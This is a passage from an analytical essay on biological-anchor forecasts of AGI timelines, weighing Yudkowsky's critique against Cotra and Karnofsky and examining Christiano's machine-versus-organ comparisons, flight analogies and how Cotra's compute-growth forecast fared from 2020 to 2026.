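The second assumption is clearly wrong. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts, so a forecaster who used the brain's 20 watts as an anchor would have expected AGI by the 1940s.

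The first assumption holds up surprisingly well for today's systems. In 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Most people would need longer than that to write a reply of several paragraphs. The comparison looks worse if we count the power a whole server draws. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as 500 brains, though it can handle many requests at once. Gemini also can't do everything a person can, so we don't know how much power an AGI would draw. But 20 watts was a far better guide to the power AI systems use than to the date when they would appear.

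Training gives a cleaner test because we can compare energy and computation for the same model. Meta reported training the largest Llama 3.1 model for about 31 million chip-hours, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. The table compares this with a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts until the age of 32.

| | Brain to age 32 | Training Llama 3.1 | Difference in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
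| Computation | 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 |
| Energy | 2 × 10^10 joules | 8 × 10^13 joules | 3.6 |
| Computation per joule | 5 × 10^13 FLOP | 5 × 10^11 FLOP | 2.0 |

The energy gap is the sum of the computation gap and the gap in how efficiently brains and chips turn energy into computation. Someone who anchors on energy has to estimate both, while someone who anchors on computation has to estimate only the first. Chip designers keep reducing the efficiency gap, which doesn't affect what a model can do. If Meta had trained the same model on chips that used half the power, it would have been just as capable, but with half the computation it would have been measurably worse, as we would expect from the relationships that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams found.

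In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky makes a similar point by listing what would persuade him to take a power-based forecast seriously. AI performance would have to improve systematically with power use, excluding wasted power. AI would also have to have shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and to have begun succeeding at tasks like vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Finally, there would have to be no better measure, and he thinks computation is one, since more power would mainly be used to perform more computation. He also sees more reason to expect people to match the brain's software than its hardware, and a machine's power use depends on both.

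So energy is not a fair parallel, and the 20-watt argument doesn't refute forecasts based on computation. But it works well against Moravec's forecast as Yudkowsky describes it. By 2010, supercomputers with the brain's estimated speed existed, as did 20-watt power supplies, and AI developers weren't being held back by a lack of either.

Part of the objection also still applies to Cotra. The relationship between computation and performance has been measured only among machines, so it doesn't show whether the brain's computation is a good guide to how much a machine needs for the same abilities. We would need evidence that compares machines with animals. Yudkowsky's dialogue touches on this when Moravec's character argues that evolution is stupid, so people who have as much computation as a brain should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that, by that reasoning, the supercomputers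 of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Yudkowsky also claims that biological anchors predictably overestimate the computation AGI will need. He says he dismissed the evolution figure as absurdly large when he first saw it in about 2006. He had not foreseen gradient descent, which developers now use to train neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce errors. But rerunning evolution appealed to people mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so he expected almost any progress in understanding to yield a method that needed less computation. Knowledge, he writes, is "a ratchet that usually only turns one way", and developers look for the method that needs the least computation.

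As an example, he suggested mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each input. He doubted this technique would matter but was sure something would. The technique did end up mattering, and DeepSeek's 2024 model V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

But a fall in the requirement makes a forecast wrong only if the forecaster didn't allow for it. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that developers will switch to methods that use computation differently, rather than follow her imagined method more efficiently. He also thinks her rate fails when applied to the past, because it implies that someone with the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 by using about 50 times as much compute. But in 2006 researchers could barely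 train networks more than a few layers deep, and had no standard way to get better results by adding much more compute.

Cotra replied in the comments that her requirement for a given year assumes a good team with a huge budget and two to five years to find a solution, so it includes whatever the team would invent in that time. She thought such a team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more compute. This definition avoids the absurd result, but it makes the rate of progress hard to check, because nobody can observe what a hypothetical team would have invented.

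Yudkowsky has the character who represents Open Philanthropy object that if biological estimates are predictably too high, someone in 1988 should have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky admits that the criticism carries some weight, and that as a teenager he owned a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" painted on it. He answers that Moravec overestimated the minimum computation that could ever be enough, which differs from the computation people would need given what they knew in 2010. The distinction is correct, but it undermines the use of Yudkowsky's claim that biological estimates are too high as a guide to dates. Someone can be sure that the requirement will fall and still expect AGI too early, because the requirement may fall more slowly than they expect.

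The character also objects that a predictable overestimate is an upper bound. If Cotra's figure is too high, the true requirement is lower, which is useful to know. If her proposed method might not work at all, the figure is not a bound, but then nobody can call it a predictable overestimate either. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now says that we would learn very little from the biological estimate on its own terms and, separately, that Cotra's dates are too late according to his own model.

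Events so far support his second claim. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The forecast was therefore probably too late, but the brain's computation may still be relevant, since underestimating growth in compute would also make the forecast too late.

### Shifting the gap, widening it, or removing the correlation

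Yudkowsky needed to revise his position because he had combined two conflicting claims about the transfer gap d. He claimed that the estimate is too high, which implies something about where d lies, but he also claimed that it is uninformative, meaning we have no idea where d lies.

A difference between brains and machines can affect the inference in three ways. It can shift d, for example if engineers need ten times less computation because chips are less noisy than neurons. A forecaster can correct for this by subtracting one order of magnitude. It can also widen the range of plausible values for d, which makes the brain's computation a less precise guide to what the machine needs. Or it can remove the correlation between the two, so that learning how much computation the brain uses shouldn't change anyone's estimate for the machine.

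A standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates makes the distinction clearer. Suppose a forecaster has a rough idea of the required computation before considering biology, with a spread of s0 orders of magnitude. The spread is a standard deviation, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies within one spread of the centre. The anchor suggests another value, with a spread of sd that comes from uncertainty about d. If both distributions are bell-shaped on a log scale and their errors are independent, the forecaster should give the anchor a weight of

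w = s0^2 / (s0^2 + sd^2)

and give the original estimate the remaining weight, 1 − w.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The forecaster starts with an estimate of 10^36 FLOP and a spread of six orders of magnitude, and the anchor's estimate is 10^30 FLOP.

| Spread of the gap (sd) | Weight on the anchor (w) | Combined estimate | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 10^30.6 FLOP | 1.9 |
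| 6 | 0.5 | 10^33 FLOP | 4.2 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 10^34.8 FLOP | 5.4 |

A spread of 12 means that the gap could easily be a trillion times larger or smaller than the forecaster's best guess. Even then, the anchor moves the estimate by more than one order of magnitude. A shift in d changes the value the anchor implies but not w. A wider range for d reduces w, but no finite range reduces it to zero, so only removing the correlation refutes the inference.

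We can tell which of these someone believes by asking how they would react to a discovery about the brain. Suppose neuroscientists found that the brain performs a thousand times more computation than Carlsmith thought. A forecaster who gives the anchor a weight of 0.5 should raise their estimate of the computation AGI needs by 1.5 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky would apparently not raise his, since he writes that neither Cotra's report nor the evolution figure influenced his own estimate at all.

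Most of his arguments don't support a weight of zero. His arguments from the speed and precision of chips and from the inefficiency of evolution shift d downwards, and our ignorance of how much builders will know at a given date widens d. Only the 20-watt argument and the remark about keys and locks bear on the correlation, and in both he overlooks that the brain and an AGI have to do many of the same things. If those things are intrinsically hard, both will probably need more computation.

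It is less clear how strong this correlation is. Machines do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computation a person's brain performs while working out the same sum, yet for decades they struggled with vision, which people find effortless. How hard a task is for a brain can therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, which is a good reason for a large standard deviation.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a LessWrong post, defends Yudkowsky with an argument about rough estimates. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But if one guess is "off by a factor of infinity", the result is too, however good the other guesses are. Averaging several anchors won't help if the same faulty reasoning produced them all.

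The warning about averaging is fair, since several of Cotra's anchors start from the same estimate of the brain's running compute. But no finite requirement can be infinitely far from a finite guess. The post would have to show that one of the guesses is too uncertain to be worth using, and it relies largely on how odd it looks that nematodes account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor. That total can still be useful as a bound. Even if worms contributed nothing to human intelligence, the bound would only be looser than necessary.

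The correlation could also disappear because of how forecasters behave. Yudkowsky cites a law he credits to Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and notes that Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away. If forecasters adjust their other assumptions until the date sounds reasonable, a different figure for the brain wouldn't change the date. Karnofsky doubts that past forecasts fit the law that neatly. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who used Cotra's report to reach medians of 15 years or less. Cotra's calculation depends on the brain estimate, but she chose the weights and several other inputs by judgement, so it's hard to rule out some unconscious adjustment.

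### What to fall back on

Yudkowsky is right that when an anchor deserves little weight, forecasters should return to what they believed without it. The formula gives the same result, since a forecaster who becomes less sure about d moves away from the anchor and back towards that earlier belief. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky rejects the view of a character called Humbali, who insists that anyone unsure of their own view should move towards the biological forecast because its wider distribution makes it more humble.

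A wide distribution can also imply high confidence about something. Yudkowsky imagines someone who reasons that people have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and so expects it to take about 50,000 more. That forecast is far more spread out than Cotra's, but it implies about 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. Humbali agrees that this would be overconfident.

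The weight also depends on how much someone already knows, so a researcher with good private information could reasonably ignore an anchor that should change a newcomer's mind. If the forecaster's original spread were two orders of magnitude instead of six, an anchor with a spread of six would get a weight of only 0.1. This fits Karnofsky's advice that Cotra's report gives people no positive reason to change their minds if they expect AI soon on grounds unrelated to biology. He recommends it mainly to people who start from the common intuition that transformative AI is nowhere close.

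### Bounds and search paths

Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky mistakes a soft bound for a prediction of how developers will build transformative AI. Cotra estimates when developers could afford one enormous training run, and reasons that somebody will plausibly have succeeded by then "through that route or any cheaper route". Karnofsky contrasts this with climate models, in which scientists try to account for every major influence on temperature and predict a particular value.

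Methods that need less compute are consistent with such a bound, so Yudkowsky's examples of better algorithms support it. To refute the bound, he has to show that the compute-intensive method would fail. He tries to do so in one passage, saying he suspected that a scaled-up GPT-style network would stop improving much at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky considers this the only part of the essay that addresses his interpretation, but he thinks something not too different from GPT would probably work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation.

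The disagreement is then about machine learning, and biology can't settle it. Mark Xu, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more compute makes it better, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. If so, a brain-sized training run might use far more compute than an old algorithm can benefit from, and the bound would depend on someone inventing a new algorithm in time.

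Adam Shimi, another commenter, defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. He described evolution and human research as two searches through the space of possible designs, along different paths and perhaps towards different regions. He thought we could learn about one search from the effort the other took only if the paths were connected, and that Cotra's defenders needed to show that they are. He accepted that a sufficiently detailed simulation of evolution would give an upper bound, but thought the bound would be too high to matter for timelines.

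Another commenter replied that the paths are connected, because AI researchers know about brains and copy some of their features. This supports the analogy somewhat, though borrowing a few ideas from neuroscience is much less than reproducing a brain. Karnofsky answered that "A and B are very different" does not decisively refute a guess that B needs no more computation than A. He also disputed that the bound was irrelevant, since Cotra's evolution anchor alone implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

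Karnofsky has the stronger argument. Different paths can require very different amounts of computation, but Shimi gives no reason to think that the engineers' path requires more. Even a very loose bound is informative. Suppose someone knows only that 10^25 FLOP is too little and 10^41 is enough, and spreads their probability evenly over the 16 orders of magnitude in between. Each order then gets about 6%. If the upper limit were 10^57 instead, each would get about 3%, so success within the next few orders of magnitude would seem half as likely.

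Yet the claim that 10^41 is enough still needs support, and for that Karnofsky relies on intuitions he admits are not tight. He expects people to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Shimi complained that the report makes many assumptions and reaches a conclusion weaker than those assumptions. A third commenter pointed out that training might need data and practice environments that nobody knows how to produce. Karnofsky thought this objection was stronger than the ones Yudkowsky concentrated on, but expected that developers with decades and a lot of money would probably overcome it.

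Yudkowsky never estimates how uncertain d is, so he gives no reason to choose a weight of zero over one of 0.2. He does offer people who insist on biology a less bad way to use it. On this view, builders who know nothing about minds would need about as much computation as evolution used, and the requirement falls towards about what one brain uses as they learn more. He thinks gradient descent has already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude. He calls this merely a clever argument for people who won't give up their anchors, and warns against using it to predict dates.

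Cotra's estimate of d has a weakness that neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky discussed. *Open Thread 422* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that most of the comparisons she used to judge how far AI methods lagged behind the brain had little to do with AI methods. They compared other machines with natural organs and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

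## Machines measured against organs and animals

The organ comparisons that Schneider-Joseph criticised come from a short document. Astral Codex Ten attributes it to Paul Christiano, whom Cotra names as a technical adviser. Christiano compared machines with organs that do similar work and estimated how much more energy or material the machines need. If the ratio were about the same in every field, a forecaster could expect it to hold for AI too and use it to estimate the transfer gap without knowing how brains work.

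Christiano concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their natural counterparts for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected a larger and more variable gap, and called the one he found "surprisingly consistent".

### Nine comparisons

The table gives his results in orders of magnitude. A positive number means that the machine does worse.

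| Machine | Natural counterpart | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy to run | 3 |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy to run | 1 to 2 |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | −1 |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay the energy spent on making it | 4 |
| Plant turning electricity into liquid methane | Liver | Time to repay the energy spent on making it | 2 |
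| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy to manufacture | 4 |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 |
| Locomotion | Animal movement | Energy to run | 2 |

To estimate the energy needed to make an organ, Christiano counted the food energy in its fat and protein, roughly one kilocalorie per gram. He converted a machine's price to energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, as if all the money were spent on electricity. He grants that this could bias the comparison in evolution's favor by up to a factor of ten.

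The dialysis row shows how rough the estimates are. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which Christiano averages to 170 watts. He didn't know how much energy kidneys use, so he assumed their share of the body's 80 watts matches their share of its mass, about 0.5%, and got roughly half a watt. The ratio is 340, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, which he rounds up to 3 in the table.

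But kidneys use much more energy than average tissue because they pump large amounts of salt back into the blood. Physiologists estimate that they use around 8% of the body's resting energy, or more than 6 watts, which cuts the gap to 1.4 orders of magnitude. Ten hours of dialysis a week, however, does only about a tenth of the filtering that healthy kidneys do, which brings the gap back up to 2.4. The final figure is close to Christiano's only because two errors of about an order of magnitude each cancel.

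For the chip, he compares a V100, which performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 300 watts, with a brain assumed to perform 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts. The brain gets 300 times as many operations from each joule, a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude. He reduces the gap to about 1.5 orders because the brain probably needs less numerical precision than the chip provides, the chip moves more data per operation than a simulated brain would need, and 10^15 is at the top of his range for the brain. Like Yudkowsky's half-million figure, the result depends on the brain's assumed speed. With Carlsmith's range, the gap before these adjustments could be anything from 0.5 to 4.5 orders.

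Some entries in the table don't match Christiano's own calculations. He calculates that a methane plant has to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as was used to build it, while a liver needs about 12 hours. The gap is 3.2 orders of magnitude, which he gives as "about 3" in the text but 2 in the table. For chip manufacturing, he estimates that matching a brain takes 20 V100s, which cost $60,000 to make, equivalent to 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. A brain contains about two kilowatt-hours of food energy, so the gap is almost 6 orders of magnitude. He lowers it to 5 in the text, but the table has 4.

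The locomotion entry rests only on notes for a future calculation. They list a 20-kilogram robot arm that lifts 5 kilograms and a 4-kilogram human arm that lifts 20. The human arm lifts 20 times as much for its weight, but that is a difference of 1.3 orders of magnitude and concerns mass, not energy. Christiano also had little confidence in his manufacturing figures. His estimate for leaves implied that a plant should repay its energy cost in about a minute, but the fastest-growing water plants take half a day.

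### How consistent the gap is

Six of the nine rows measure how efficiently something runs, which is the closest match to running compute. The midpoints of their ranges are gaps of 3, 1.5, −1, 1.5, 3.5 and 2 orders of magnitude, with a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.6. Without the solar panel, which is the −1, the mean rises to 2.3 and the standard deviation falls to 0.9. Christiano's summary of two to three orders therefore describes the other five machines quite well, but a forecaster would need a reason to exclude the solar panel.

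A standard deviation of 1.6 orders of magnitude is small for this subject. In Cotra's formula, each extra order of magnitude in running compute adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to training compute, so a difference of 1.6 moves the date by about five years at 3.6-fold annual growth. But six cases are too few to show how unusual the next might be. If they were a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, the 95% range for a seventh case would run from a machine 400 times better than nature to one a million times worse. They are not a random sample, and Christiano wrote that he would like a more representative one, though he found it hard to say what that would mean.

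He also noticed a bias in the choice of organs. An artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless to patients, so nobody would invest in developing it. Researchers don't understand many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them. Comparisons tend to exist where engineers have had some success, which makes the gap between machines and organisms look smaller than it would across everything organisms do.

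Astral Codex Ten notes that the table's estimates span five orders of magnitude and would have been different at another time, since solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now. The review still finds the table helpful because nature usually outperforms engineers by a finite amount, often a few orders of magnitude, which a forecaster can add to the error bars. This is a fair reading if the error bars are wide enough to include cases like the solar panel.

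### The quantity Cotra needed

Cotra needed to know how many more operations an artificial network performs than a brain does to achieve the same thing. None of the nine rows measures that, and even the V100 row compares only the energy used per operation. To apply the dialysis machine comparison to neural networks, we have to assume that engineers fall about as far short of evolution in designing algorithms as they do in designing kidneys.

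Cotra set her allowance at one order of magnitude, below Christiano's typical range, and also drew on comparisons between AI programs and animals with similar amounts of computing power. DeepMind's StarCraft program takes about as much compute to run as a honeybee's brain, and she judged the two about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten asks what they are supposed to be equally impressive at, since bees don't play StarCraft and the program can't find nectar. The comparison does measure computation, whereas comparing the energy use of a dialysis machine and a kidney does not, but the machine and the kidney at least do the same job.

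Christiano's comparisons are also between finished products. The energy a kidney uses doesn't depend on how many generations it took to evolve, and the price of a dialysis machine includes only a small part of the research that made it possible. Forecasting AI timelines requires estimating the resources needed to reach a working design.

Manufacturing costs look like a better guide to training, and Cotra cited them when she multiplied the lifetime anchor by 1,000. But the two kilowatt-hours in Christiano's calculation cover only the energy in the brain's tissue. They exclude the 5,600 kilowatt-hours that the brain uses by age 32, and therefore almost all of the process that corresponds to training.

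### Flight on two scales

AI Impacts (2020), a group that researches AI timelines, compared flying animals and machines more carefully. It calculated how far each can fly on a given amount of energy, and also multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass to account for the weight moved. Where their inputs were uncertain, Ronny Fernandez, the main author, and his colleagues made high and low estimates, which always differed by less than a factor of ten. The table gives the central values.

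| Flyer | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) | Mass × distance per energy (kilogram-metres per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 1,490 | 112 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aircraft) | 32 | 0.12 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Paramotor | 0.36 | 0.079 |
| Wright Model B | 0.16 | 0.078 |
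| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.083 | 0.38 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.038 | 0.17 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.0078 | 0.47 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |

Whether a butterfly or a Boeing 747 is more efficient depends on the measure. The butterfly travels 170 million times as far per unit of energy, but the 747 is three times as efficient when the measure also counts the mass moved. Most of this change comes from the 747 weighing about half a billion times as much as the butterfly, which has little to do with how well either is designed.

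When the comparison accounts for mass, the result also depends on a single machine. AI Impacts concludes on its *power of evolution* page, which covers only nine of the machines, that nature has the most energy-efficient flight. The albatross is 3.6 times as efficient as the 747, the best of those nine. In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, a very light drone with solar cells on its wings, which is 50 times as efficient as the albatross.

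The Zephyr's score looks like an artefact of how its energy use was counted. In steady level flight, multiplying the second measure by the strength of gravity (9.8 m/s²) gives the lift-to-drag ratio multiplied by the share of energy that pushes the aircraft forward. The result is 6 for the 747, which is about right for an airliner with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and engines that are 35% efficient. It is nearly 1,100 for the Zephyr, though even the best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 70. The drone can score that high only if the calculation leaves out most of the solar energy that kept it in the air.

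The albatross benefits in a similar way. It scores 22, close to its lift-to-drag ratio, even though muscles turn only about a quarter of food energy into work, so the wind must supply much of the rest of the work. If neither got free energy, the albatross and the 747 would probably score about the same.

It makes sense that birds and airliners perform about equally well, because both are fairly close to the same aerodynamic limits. As with Watt's engines and horses, the task largely determines the resources needed. But engineers took a long time to match birds. The Wright Flyer of 1903 is more relevant to AI timelines than a mature airliner, because the forecasts concern the first machine that works. The Flyer scored about 50 times worse than the albatross when mass is counted along with distance, a gap of 1.7 orders of magnitude, and 1,800 times worse on distance alone.

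AI Impacts calls all this weak evidence. Its researchers chose the cases informally, partly by looking for machines likely to do well, and could no longer remember why they had included some of the planes. They looked for data on tiny drones but found none. Also, neither the animals nor the machines were designed purely to do well on the measures used. An albatross has to feed and breed as well as fly, and the Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person across the English Channel.

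### Engines and bird muscle

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), proposes an engine's power-to-weight ratio as a guide to when people would learn to fly, which energy efficiency would have predicted poorly. He imagines a forecaster in the late 1800s who predicts aircraft soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscles. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, that feathers may do things canvas can't, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce a bird. The forecast comes true even though the sceptic is right about birds.

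Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he looked at any data. While drafting the essay, he checked that the ratio for the Wright Flyer's engine was close to that of bird muscle, then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. Nanjajjar found that the ratio had improved steadily and that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched birds.

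The data have gaps. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines, most steam engine figures include the whole locomotive, and the bird figure comes from one species. Kokotajlo thinks corrections would hardly change the graph, because even a twofold error in the bird figure would move the crossing point only slightly.

He draws a parallel with a network as large as the human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Once developers can afford this, he suggests, the remaining details may take only a few more years. He claims that more power makes it easier to find a design that works, not that a bad design will work if someone makes it bigger. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, he says, would have failed even with a far better engine. His example is unfortunate, though. He described a simple craft with two rotors and a low centre of gravity that anyone could build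 if engines were 100 times better, but later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable, so people would still have to solve some problems even with plenty of power.

Kokotajlo has a stronger argument that the brain's complexity is hardly any evidence that AI is hard to build. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for transformative AI. Brains would still look as intricate and efficient as they do, because animals can't sustain brains ten times larger or childhoods ten times longer. Evolution has to build in instincts and shortcuts that engineers could do without. So we would see the same complexity whether AI is easy or hard to build.

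A sceptic therefore has to show that AI needs some particular property of the brain, and that developers won't find a way to reproduce it soon after they have enough compute. Kokotajlo constructs such an argument about the ability to learn from little data. AI that runs companies or designs chips might need this ability because the world changes too fast for slow learners, and decades of research hadn't produced it. He considers this a good argument but doesn't accept it, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need the energy efficiency of birds, which turned out to be false.

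### What flight leaves open

Kokotajlo says the history of flight seems to show that who flew first depended on insight, while the decade in which it happened depended on engines. The claim about insight is well supported. The essay *Brains, planes, blimps and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, developed simple models of lift, and tested them with gliders and wind tunnels.

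In 1903, their rival Samuel Langley tested an aircraft whose engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed less than 100 kilograms, giving it more than three times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wrights' engine. The aircraft crashed into the Potomac on both attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights flew, so a powerful engine was clearly not enough. But this also fits Kokotajlo's claim about decades, since somebody solved the remaining problems soon after good engines became available.

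This is weak evidence because it is one case, and he picked it. A reader of the essay suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Stars show that fusion can release energy, and temperature is an obvious variable to track. By 1978 a machine at Princeton had heated its fuel to about 60 million degrees, four times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Nearly half a century later, no fusion plant supplies electricity. A forecaster who expected fusion power within a few years of matching the Sun's temperature would have been badly wrong, because stars also rely on their enormous size and gravity to hold their fuel together.

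In hindsight, one can always find a variable that works and another that doesn't. Astral Codex Ten describes a fictional Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and predicts that spaceships will arrive when ships are as wide as the Moon. Assuming that ship size doubles every 18 years, he predicts 2052.

Power-to-weight ratio is a much better measure than the size of ships, and people had a reason to choose it in advance. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley argued that flight required an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. He could argue this because he understood the forces on a wing well enough to see what was missing. The case for brain-sized compute is weaker, because although more compute reliably improves neural networks, nobody has a theory that identifies the brain's amount as the point where general intelligence becomes possible.

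Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for the brain-and-lifetime milestone and would like someone to investigate whether it is typical. A typical gap would be hard to define, because the size of the gap depends on the measure used. The Wright Flyer's gap was close to zero on power-to-weight but 1.7 orders of magnitude on energy efficiency.

### What would make a constant gap believable

The organ comparisons came up again in December 2025, when Yudkowsky asked in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* whether he was being unfair to Open Philanthropy. He described biologically anchored timelines as "facially absurd". A commenter in the same thread, who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defended the approach as flawed but better than every other way of predicting timelines. The commenter also addressed the objection that people and nature work by completely different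 mechanisms, replying that this style of reasoning "kinda sorta works" in a few cases where we know the answer.

The same commenter nevertheless called the argument crazy in an absolute sense. It relies on the hypothesis that, at any given time, the gap between natural and engineered solutions is about the same in every field. Nothing about how kidneys and eyes work would lead us to expect this, and the commenter considered Christiano's few pages of estimates very fragile support. But several things would make the hypothesis more believable:

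- a fixed rule for which measures count, clear enough for someone else to repeat the comparisons
- a reason for applying the gap to the size of a network rather than, for example, to the computation used in training
- more precise estimates and many more cases
- a similar pattern when researchers compare nature with the machines of 1950 or 2000
- at least a rough theory of why the gap should be constant, and a check that the forecast uses it correctly.

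The commenter sketched such a theory. Evolution and engineering both search a huge space of possible designs, and both are far from finding the best ones. In any field, how well each does may depend mainly on how much of the space it has searched. If so, the gap between them would reflect the difference in their searching power, and would be similar for every measure that both had tried to improve.

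This theory gives a possible reason to leave out the solar panel. Plants often get more light than they can use, so selection for converting as much of it as possible may have been weak. Leaving the panel out would be legitimate if the rule had been set before the results were known. Because the rule came afterwards, it shows only that the six rows can be made to look consistent. The theory also shouldn't apply where the machine and the animal are both near a physical limit, as airliners and birds are, because the gap then shrinks towards zero however different the searching power behind them is.

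Christiano's historical notes allow a crude test of whether the gap between machines and nature stays the same across fields over time. He estimates that chips became about 1,000 times more energy-efficient between 2000 and the V100, which was released in 2017. The gap between chips and brains would therefore have been about 4.5 orders of magnitude in 2000, compared with 1.5 for the V100. Camera sensors improved by only one or two orders from the early 1990s, and he found little sign of progress between 2003 and 2008. Chips and sensors were probably about equally far behind nature around 2000, but they were some two orders apart when he wrote. The gap could stay the same across fields only if they all improved at the same rate, and these two did not.

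Defenders of the theory could reply that the chip industry spent far more on research, so it searched more designs. That is plausible, but it abandons the claim that there is a constant. A forecaster would then need to know how much effort had gone into AI algorithms compared with chips, cameras and dialysis machines, and how much progress each unit of effort produces.

More data could help settle this, and AI Impacts planned to collect it. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists more than 30 problems, from jumping and adhesion to detecting sound, and proposes to track how engineers' solutions improved over time. It would also compare nature's best efficiency with that of the first machine to match nature, which is much closer to what AI forecasters need than a comparison with modern products. The project page still has no results. The commenter in the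 2025 thread thought it was reasonable for Open Philanthropy not to do this work itself, since few people could have done it and most of them had something more important to do.

Another participant questioned whether such a weak argument should change anyone's mind, since there will be plenty of bad arguments for any date and finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. The commenter agreed that this would apply to an argument unconnected to the facts, but gave biological anchors a "medium" probability of being a good general framework and expected many of the details to change. An error-prone argument can reasonably move someone a long way if they start with only vague opinions, as the weighting formula also implies.

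## What the years 2020 to 2026 tested

There are now six years of data to check Cotra's forecast against. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast in February 2026, drawing on John Crox's 2025 report card for a successor model that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Davidson kept Cotra's method but added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

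### Growth forecast and growth observed

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's data, the actual rate was 10.7-fold. According to Alexander, they came close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall. They didn't account for longer training runs, which made a small difference. Their big mistake was estimating algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

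The forecast of 3.6-fold yearly growth combines a 1.3-fold gain from algorithmic progress with roughly 2.8-fold growth in physical compute. In Epoch AI's data, the gain from algorithmic progress was threefold a year and physical compute grew 3.6-fold. On a log scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall.

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. The compute needed for the image classifiers she relied on as evidence halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a clear benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task with little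 left to improve, and that later research found progress up to ten times faster on hard tasks. Using the unadjusted 68%, Cotra would still have expected growth of only 4.7-fold a year, so most of the error was already in her evidence.

Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn had called the model overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and the halving time of compute prices as fixed numbers instead of distributions. Cotra knew that her figure for algorithmic progress was shaky, but the model's range of dates didn't reflect that uncertainty.

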